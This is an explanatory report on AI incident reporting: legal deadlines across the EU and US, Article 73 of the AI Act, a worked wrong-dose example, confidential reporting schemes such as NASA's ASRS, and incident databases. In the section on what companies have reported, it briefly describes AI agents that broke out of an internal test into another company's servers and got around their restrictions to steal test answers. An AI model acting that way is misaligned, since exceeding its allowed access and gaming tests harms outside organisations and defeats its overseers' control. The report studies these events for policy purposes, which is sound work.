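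| US medical-device reporting rule | Manufacturer; hospital | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals report injuries to the manufacturer | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also malfunctions | Manufacturer 30 days, or 5 work days if urgent; hospital 10 work days | In force |
| US crash reporting order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Listed kinds of crash | 5 days; monthly for minor automated-driving crashes | Issued 2021, relaxed June 2025 |
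| US aviation rule, Part 830 | Aircraft operator | National Transportation Safety Board | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately; written accident report in 10 days | In force |

The security laws require a first notice within hours or a few days, because a quick warning may help the next target keep the same attacker out. The medical-device laws allow more time, which suits faults that take time to understand. Among the AI laws, those in New York and Illinois use the 72-hour deadline familiar from security, while the EU's uses the medical-device deadlines.

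One AI incident can trigger several reporting deadlines. If an attacker tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' accounts, the bank may owe notices under both the GDPR and DORA. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations work out which regimes apply to each of their AI systems during the first 30 days of preparing for AI incidents. The newest security duty in the table took effect on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers had to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

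### Why Article 73 binds almost nobody yet

Article 73 contains the AI Act's main reporting duty, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for these systems through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

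The Omnibus left Article 73 under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it postponed other rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to be formally in force while applying to almost nobody.

The Commission has also not issued final guidance. The Act required the Commission to do so by August 2025, but it opened a consultation on a draft only on 26 September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A Council of the EU document on the Omnibus still lists the guidance as under preparation. Companies have time to prepare, and the potential fines give them a reason to do so. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine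 for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office in Brussels will supervise the system and, once Article 73 takes effect, receive its serious incident reports, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model would then deal mostly with one authority instead of up to 27.

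Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a duty to report, but Article 55 requires only that they do so "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

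### What companies have reported so far

The AI Office has had few reports to test these rules on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to Euractiv, OpenAI reported this attack but not the RubyGems incident.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Hennis noted that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that none of the code's deadlines was written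 for this kind of event.

The Office's first enforcement steps have been requests for information. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission's further questions in November also covered where incidents had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In an open letter, civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market.

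Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An internal test that escapes into another company's servers is hard to classify, since nobody meant it to be a real-world test. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

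In the United States, no agent break-out had clearly met the states' threshold by the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the Hugging Face attack against the one category that needs no injury or damage, in which a model deceives its developer. Each of its conditions raises doubts:

- **Deception.** The agents got around their restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything.
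- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and it had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so its connection to a catastrophe is remote.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't settle these points without an investigation, even though a report is meant to produce that information. This seems right, and a better trigger would be something the developer can see on the first day, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's computers.

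The public can't yet tell how many reports California has received. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027.

### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines differ in what starts them. In US aviation, the event itself starts the deadline. If a required crew member falls too ill to work, the airline must call the investigators at once, whatever the reason. Under DORA, the four-hour limit starts when the bank decides that an incident is major, so the law also sets an outer limit of 24 hours to stop banks from delaying that decision.

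According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

The second limit is partly circular, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system "directly or indirectly" led to the harm. A provider that knows a patient bled, but not whether its software was responsible, could say that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. EU guidance for medical devices avoids this problem by counting the deadline from when anyone at the manufacturer first hears of a potentially reportable event. AI providers would be wise to count from the same point.

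Establishing a causal link between the system and the harm is harder for AI than for most products. A language model may not repeat its mistake when tested, whereas an engineer can test a broken pump to find the fault. A person also usually acts on the output before harm occurs, as when a doctor prescribes a dose that an AI assistant recommended. The word "indirectly" is meant to cover such cases, and the Commission's draft guidance gives the similar example of a doctor misled by an AI system's reading of a scan.

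Statistical harm is the hardest case. In the earlier example, the faulty assistant increases serious bleeds across the 40 hospitals from 80 to 100 a month.

share of bleeds due to the assistant = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

Without good records, nobody can tell which 20 of the 100 bleeds the assistant caused. The manufacturer should report all 100 if a 20% chance counts as a "reasonable likelihood", but need not report any if it doesn't. EU device makers' duty to report trends fits this situation far better, but Article 73 has no equivalent.

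Under the Act, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A manufacturer that rents its model from a developer may find this hard to guarantee, because the developer can change the model at any time. This is another reason for the manufacturer to secure a copy of the faulty version by contract.

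### Same numbers as medical devices, different triggers

The AI Act's reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are the same as those in the EU Medical Device Regulation. Both laws also allow an incomplete first report and refer to a causal link in similar words. The AI Act's scheme probably comes from the Medical Device Regulation, since both are EU product safety laws.

The triggers, however, differ in ways that matter.

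| | AI Act, Article 73 | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; widespread infringement | Serious public health threat |
| 10 days | Death | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health |
| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents |
| Near misses | Not covered | Covered if the malfunction might have led to death or serious deterioration in health |

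The case of the patient who bled could therefore fall under a 10-day reporting limit in device law but a 15-day limit in the AI Act. The difference in the last row is more important. The AI Act adopted device law's set of deadlines but not its requirement that manufacturers report a dangerous malfunction even if someone caught it in time to prevent harm.

The match lets device makers use the reporting procedures they already have, and lets makers of other AI systems borrow years of official guidance on terms such as "aware". Companies also won't have to report every injury twice, because for AI in medical devices, Article 73 leaves injuries to device law and requires reports only of breached fundamental-rights obligations. Under the draft guidance, only significant, large-scale interference with those rights counts, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance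 for serious AI incidents*. If the dosing assistant regularly gave worse doses to patients from one ethnic group, that might qualify.

The borrowed deadlines have a weakness, because a faulty model update reaches every customer at once, while many device faults affect only one unit or batch. In the earlier example, 60 patients received wrong doses in the first week. At that rate, about 130 would have received one by the fifteenth day, when the authority might first hear of the problem. The law requires companies to report "immediately" and sets 15 days only as the outer limit, but companies tend to plan around such limits.

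### The wrong dose, with dates

Suppose the developer updates the model on Monday, 7 December 2026, and the assistant counts as a medical device. The hospital calls the manufacturer the day after the patient bleeds. The following Monday, the manufacturer finds wrong doses at other hospitals and tells the developer.

| Date | If the hospitals are in the EU | If the hospitals are in the US |
|---|---|---|
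| Mon 7 December: faulty update | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Wed 9 December: patient bleeds | Hospital's duties depend on national law | Hospital's 10 work days begin |
| Thu 10 December: hospital calls the manufacturer | Manufacturer's 10 and 15 days begin | Manufacturer's 30 days begin |
| Fri 11 December: manufacturer hears of the two caught errors | A further 15 days begin | A further 30 days begin |
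| Mon 14 December: manufacturer finds errors elsewhere and tells the developer | 2 days begin if this is a public health threat; developer's 15 days under the code begin | 5 work days begin if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| Wed 16 December | Manufacturer's report of the public health threat | |
| Sun 20 December | Manufacturer's report of the bleed, if unanticipated | |
| Mon 21 December | | Manufacturer's urgent report to the FDA |
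| Wed 23 December | | Hospital's report of the injury to the manufacturer |
| Fri 25 December | Manufacturer's report of the bleed, if its risk analysis had covered this fault | |
| Sat 26 December | Manufacturer's reports of the two caught errors | |
| Tue 29 December | Developer's report to the AI Office, if its model counts as posing systemic risk | |
| Sat 9 January 2027 | | Manufacturer's report of the injury to the FDA |
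| Sun 10 January 2027 | | Manufacturer's reports of the two malfunctions |

In the EU, the manufacturer must also report its correction, such as a return to the old model, before making it. If the matter is urgent, the manufacturer can make the correction before reporting it, and it should do so here.

Almost every report comes from the manufacturer, although the developer made the change that caused the harm. The developer's own report is the least certain one in the table, because it depends on whether the AI Office expects to hear about a single injury in a product that another company built. The developer's deadline also starts to run only when it learns that its model was involved, and none of these laws clearly obliges the manufacturer to tell the developer, though a contract could.

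Most of the other laws never come into play:

- **Article 73 of the AI Act.** The rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028, and device law will cover this injury even then.
- **The three state laws.** One patient's injury from an ordinary wrong answer is far below their thresholds.
- **The GDPR.** No breach of security exposed, altered or destroyed personal data.
- **NIS2 and CIRCIA.** Nobody compromised the hospital's systems. If a technician found signs of tampering, the EU hospital would probably have 24 hours to send its first warning under NIS2.
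- **The Cyber Resilience Act.** It exempts medical devices.
- **DORA, the crash reporting order and the aviation rule.** They cover other industries.

Without medical-device law, probably no government would learn of this incident unless the developer reported it to the AI Office, which is uncertain. If a general chatbot not sold as a medical device gave the same wrong advice, the incident might well go unreported in both the EU and the US.

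### What the forms ask for

The required contents of a report vary as much as the deadlines. California law requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report on the Hugging Face attack could leave out, including how OpenAI detected the attack, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and when the company planned to resume testing.

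At the other extreme, the OECD's framework has 29 criteria, and the ISO/IEC 25870 draft expands them to 36. Garris sorts the draft's elements into five groups: administrative details, the incident and its harm (the largest group), the AI system, the analysis, and other information. The drafters have kept the draft compatible with the OECD framework and compared it with existing forms, including those for medical devices and consumer products.

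The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission gives an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The template for high-risk systems is still a draft. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's approach with the OECD's and with a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

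| | European Commission | OECD | CSET proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Database, serial or batch number; software version | Context of use, degree of autonomy, other systems involved | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets |
| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor; types such as misuse and overreliance | Detailed causal categories from the start |
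| The harm | Mainly users | Also groups such as children, businesses and trade unions | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

The Commission's two-stage approach is the most realistic for a first report, since the cause can take weeks to find. But its questions about the product would work badly for the dosing assistant, because the manufacturer's software version was the same on Monday evening as on Sunday and only the model underneath had changed. The OECD's question about other systems is more likely to reveal that change. Sidhu and colleagues point out that even an incident's "end date" is ambiguous, since it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

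The ISO/IEC draft deliberately leaves out who should report, when and to whom, which is most of what a company needs to know on the first day of an incident. According to Garris, it also doesn't cover who should own a reporting system or how to design and run one.

This restraint makes the draft easier for countries with different laws to adopt, but a company could complete all 36 elements and still not know where to send them. The standard would be most useful as a template for a single internal record that lawyers could use to fill in each authority's form. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* lists it as under development, and Garris gives a target publication date in October 2027.

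### How much should companies have to report?

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for CSET in 2025, argue for mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses. Individually minor events can reveal a serious pattern, as the wrong doses that nurses caught would. If a law requires reports only after serious harm, the government mainly learns of events it would have heard about anyway. But reporting more events means more work for companies and for the authorities that have to read the reports, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

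On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum warned at NIST's May workshop about haste, accidental triggers and mistaking a mandate for the capacity to respond. US crash reporting offers some evidence for both sides.

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. The companies did not have to decide whether the technology was at fault. For serious crashes, they had one day to send a first report and ten days to update it. The order is close to what Dixon and Frase want, though it does not cover near misses.

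The order produced information that nobody had before. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. But the figures didn't show that Teslas were more dangerous. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for customer complaints, and the reports did not include how far the cars had driven. Under a broad AI reporting rule, the developers that monitor their models most closely would likewise appear to have the most incidents. Some might respond by monitoring less, unless the law also set a minimum standard for monitoring.

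The evidence only partly supports the Forum's point about haste. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025, but the best-known reporting failure under the order had little to do with speed. After the Cruise crash described earlier, neither the company's first report nor its ten-day update mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although staff knew. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because some of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. More time for analysis would not have fixed either problem. Short deadlines are reasonable if the first notice can be brief and incomplete, as most of the laws in the table allow.

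The concern about accidentally triggering a reporting deadline is more persuasive. Several of these deadlines start to run when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a competitor's warning can make it aware, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not receive such warnings. Assurances that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing reduce the fear of liability, but they don't remove the duty to report. Legislators could exempt a company that only passes on information about another company's incident.

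CIRCIA supports the Forum's last point, about capacity. Congress passed the law in March 2022 and gave CISA until October 2025 to write the final rule, but CISA missed that deadline. Its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce an estimated 210,000 reports by 2033. CISA expected the rule to cost industry about $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. A state office that receives AI reports without a comparable budget might be able to do little with them beyond filing them.

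The wider trigger still seems the better choice, provided that most reports take little work. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. For less urgent matters, they suggest periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine. NHTSA already accepts monthly reports of minor automated-driving crashes. For AI, a company could notify the authority within three days when someone is seriously hurt or an agent breaks into an outsider's systems, and send a monthly count of caught errors and other near misses. In the dosing case, the authority would have seen a sudden rise in corrected doses in the December count, even if no patient had bled.

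## Confidential reporting and learning across organisations

A law can require a company to report an injury, but it does little to reveal a mistake that hurt nobody and that only one employee noticed, because that employee has to choose to report it. US aviation has collected such voluntary reports for 50 years, starting after a crash that one might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no means of warning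 TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which does research and has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded largely by the FAA.

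### What NASA does with a pilot's report

Anyone can send a report, about something that went wrong or something that might. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how its staff handle them:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days.
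2. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones need a full analysis.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, put the report in a public database and destroy the original.
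6. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that can fix it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection. NASA leaves the names on them and passes crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The stamped strip is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

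- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. It can still act on information from other sources, such as radar recordings. The waiver spares individuals only a penalty from the regulator, and it does not protect airlines from lawsuits.

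NASA can't order anyone to fix a reported hazard, but others have acted on its alerts. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that gave the wrong direction for a holding pattern. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one for every 280 reports.

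### Does it make flying safer?

The best evidence is a long list of specific repairs like these, along with some larger changes. NASA says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and to the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. Nobody has measured how many accidents the system prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. NASA noted at the system's fortieth anniversary that the reports were only one of 185 sources the FAA and the industry were using. It would therefore be very hard to separate their effect from everything else that has made flying safer.

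A fall in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that fatal accidents will become rarer. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that no one had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of non-fatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents.

The number of reports is an even weaker guide, because it depends on who chooses to file. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. NASA called the 2023 figure a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may well be right, but an increase in safety problems would also have raised the total. The waiver probably also skews which events get reported, since a pilot who has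 strayed from an assigned altitude has more to gain from filing than one who has noticed a badly drawn chart.

Confidential reports are most useful for explaining why something happened. A flight recorder shows that an aircraft descended too early, but not what the pilot thought the controller had said. Similarly, logs could show that a doctor accepted a wrong dose suggested by an AI assistant, but only the doctor can say that she had stopped checking because the assistant was usually right.

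### Patient safety and the errors nobody writes down

US hospitals have had a similar arrangement since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which compares cases from many hospitals. With few exceptions, a patient's lawyer can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. The protection doesn't cover the medical record. In the dosing case, the pharmacist's frank account of the night would be privileged, but the patient could still obtain her chart, which shows the dose.

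Reports of faulty medical devices go into a separate FDA database called MAUDE, which anyone can search. Manufacturers and hospitals must report to it, while doctors and patients may choose to. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and doesn't confirm in each case that the device caused the harm. It warns users not to calculate how often problems occur from these reports. For about 20 years, it also let some manufacturers report well-known problems in summaries that never appeared in MAUDE. It ended the practice in 2019 and published the data, which covered about 5.7 million events.

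Medicine has an advantage over aviation because researchers can check patients' records and count the events that staff failed to report. Classen and colleagues (2011) did this at three US hospitals and found 393 harmful events by all methods combined. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them. A 2012 study by the US health department's inspector general found less under-reporting, but staff had still not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients. In most of those cases, they hadn't thought they should report the event.

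Confidentiality doesn't help when people don't see an error as something to report. A nurse who regards a wrong dose as an ordinary slip will not report it, even if the system protects her. An AI reporting scheme would have the same problem, and for a general chatbot there is no medical record to check afterwards for unreported errors.

### How security teams share flaws and attacks

Security specialists disclose software flaws publicly but share details of attacks mostly within closed groups.

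Researchers who find a software flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, before they publish. The maker tries to reproduce the flaw, so someone with access to the code has normally checked the claim. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, then gives the flaw a CVE identifier. The CVE programme depends heavily on one funder, the US government. In April 2025 the government's contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, came within hours of expiring before CISA extended it.

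Companies share information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. US banks set up one of the first in 1999. A bank that finds a new phishing campaign can send the details to other members, with a coloured label showing how widely they may be shared. In 2015 Congress passed a law protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing such details, but the law had an expiry date, and the protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025.

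### Why companies would rather discuss attacks than faults

Companies have no comparable habit of sharing information about faults in their own products. When criminals attack a bank, the bank is a victim and its competitors may be next, so sharing details of the attack does it little harm and may bring useful warnings in return. But if the dosing assistant's manufacturer wrote to its competitors that its product sometimes ignores kidney results, a patient who bled a month later could use that message to show that the manufacturer knew. McGregor told NIST's workshop that AI security is technically and bureaucratically hard "but commercially simpler".

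US evidence law can also discourage companies from recording what they learn from incidents. A plaintiff generally can't use a repair as proof that the product was defective, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But most courts allow the internal investigation that led to the repair as evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to fix the fault and write down as little as possible about why it happened.

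NASA saw the same pressures in airlines' internal reporting programmes. Fear of liability can distort an investigation even when staff have some immunity, and an airline may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. If the airline doesn't share its reports, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened with Flight 514.

The case for separating AI incident reports from liability is that a company whose report can be used as evidence will write it late, with its lawyers, and leave out the parts that would help others. Injured people then gain little from access to the report, because the company never writes a candid one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses.

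The main objection is that injured people need this evidence. They need it more with AI than with aircraft, because the companies hold nearly everything that could explain a wrong dose. A broad privilege could leave the patient with a chart that records the dose but no way to prove why it was wrong. Even protecting near-miss reports has a drawback, because the next injured patient would want to prove that the manufacturer had already heard about the two errors the nurses caught.

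The older systems suggest a workable compromise, which is to protect only the account that someone writes for the reporting system. Courts could still obtain logs, model versions and change records, as they can medical records, and incidents that injured someone would get no protection, as with accidents in ASRS. EU law is already moving towards more access. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and lets them presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

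The ASRS waiver benefits individuals, so it does little to support immunity for AI companies. The closer equivalent is a reporting channel for engineers. At NIST's workshop, Turri suggested one that would remove identities so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures in detail without fear.

Such a channel would have two problems that NASA didn't. First, anonymity is harder in a small field. Thousands of pilots fly into Los Angeles, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular fault in a particular training run, and their employer could easily guess who wrote a report. Second, the FAA could offer pilots something valuable because it controls their licences, but AI engineers don't need a licence. They fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a neutral research agency couldn't waive either.

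### What AI has now

The collections that exist for AI differ a good deal in who can use them and how much anyone checks.

| System | Who can submit | Who can read | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Anyone | Editors review each report, mostly against news coverage |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; software collects news stories | Anyone | Software sorts and summarises the stories |
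| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | A community of participating organisations, in anonymised form | Unclear from its public description |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members | No outside body |
| Huntr, a reward scheme for flaws in AI software | Registered users | Anyone, after disclosure | Entries are reproducible |

The AI Incident Database is the closest to a public ASRS in that anyone can submit a report. Its editors work mainly from published stories, so they can confirm that a newspaper reported a harmful answer but usually can't determine why the model gave it. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the database uses a leaderboard to encourage submissions, and that few people have studied how to help members of the public report incidents when they know little about the technology.

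The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. In spring 2026, one editor was searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). Atherton (2026) reported 108 new entries from the three months to January, including one about an event from 2020. A chart of entries by date added would therefore partly reflect how much time the editors spent working.

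The OECD's monitor is larger because it is automated. A typical entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Trump Spreads MedBed Conspiracy Theory* (2025), has an AI-written summary and an explanation of why the event was classed as an incident or hazard. According to a disclaimer, nothing in the monitor represents the OECD's official views.

The two closed schemes could hold better information, because their companies can report first-hand. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum lists three things its members exchange: exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An ordinary wrong answer that nobody exploited fits none of these categories. The members share roughly what one would expect given the incentives around liability.

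Anonymous reporting of AI incidents has barely begun. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine incident collections in July 2026 and found only one, with 32 entries, that drew on anonymous reports. Their scheme for describing AI security incidents, which lets reporters stay anonymous, has become the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. The scheme records where in the supply chain a flaw arose, so that someone can warn the other companies affected.

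Security disclosure practices fit AI imperfectly because many AI flaws can cause harm without an attacker, and one flaw may affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting any flaw in a general-purpose model, including biased or dangerous answers. Developers would accept these reports from outsiders and promise not to sue people who tested in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. The developers would do most of the verification, as software makers do now. However, if a jailbreak cannot be fully fixed, a 90-day disclosure deadline could lead to its publication while it still works.

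### Reports can double while harm per use falls

The number of reports in any of these collections is the product of three things:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

The number of incident reports can rise even as an AI system becomes safer. Suppose hospitals ask AI dosing assistants for 100,000 recommendations in one year, one in 1,000 harms a patient, and a tenth of the harms are reported. That gives 10 reports. The next year, the hospitals ask for 400,000 recommendations, and a better model reduces the rate of harm to one in 2,000. If a tenth of the harms are still reported, there are 20 reports, twice as many as the year before, though each recommendation is half as likely to harm a patient. If a newspaper story prompts staff to report a fifth of the harms instead, there are 40.

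Only the number of reports is normally public. The missing denominator is the number of uses, which companies seldom publish in a helpful form.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

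| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

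On these estimates, chatbots had become considerably safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses still rose by 1.6 million. Someone who looked only at the monitor would conclude instead that chatbots had become far more dangerous. A developer would want to know that its safeguards were working, and a health department that more people were getting bad responses.

The estimates are rough. They start from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they assume the same rate for other companies' chatbots. The 60% figure for response quality comes from OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in a simulation, 59% of the results showed more use with less harm per use, 10% showed rising harm per use, and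 32% were inconclusive. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how many attempts they make.

Their work also shows that a total can mean little when nobody has checked what is in it. Software counted two harms in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters.

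### Borrowing from epidemiology

Public health agencies have a similar problem in an epidemic. Test results arrive late, people with mild symptoms never take a test, and a frightening news story sends more people to the doctor. Epidemiologists correct for these effects to estimate how many people are currently ill, a method called nowcasting. Abraham and colleagues tried the same method on the AI Incident Database. They adjusted the number of incidents for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention. They then used a set of rules to assign each month to one of six phases, which range from no known incidents through rapid expansion to a rare and well-controlled problem.

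The method was tested on self-driving cars because California's collision data for them is close to the truth. Companies that test such cars there must report every collision within ten days and state how many miles the cars drove. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect).

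The phases matched no better. The database and the state's records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares the two:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The database was almost no help in predicting which phase the state's records would show, probably because journalists write about dramatic crashes and ignore minor ones. Delay didn't explain the failure, since shifting one series by up to six months hardly improved the agreement.

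Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should make the judgement, with the statistics as one input. They read the database's entries themselves and picked out Waymo's first reported crash in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after the dragging incident in 2023. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history and had seen the state's figures. As they acknowledge, these events also reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

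Abraham and colleagues' second case, deepfakes, has no official record to compare with. They measured use by counting how many people had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are a very indirect guide to how many scams people attempt. The method found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw numbers jumped. They link the date to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023. The rise may still be real, but those releases can't explain why it began in 2022.

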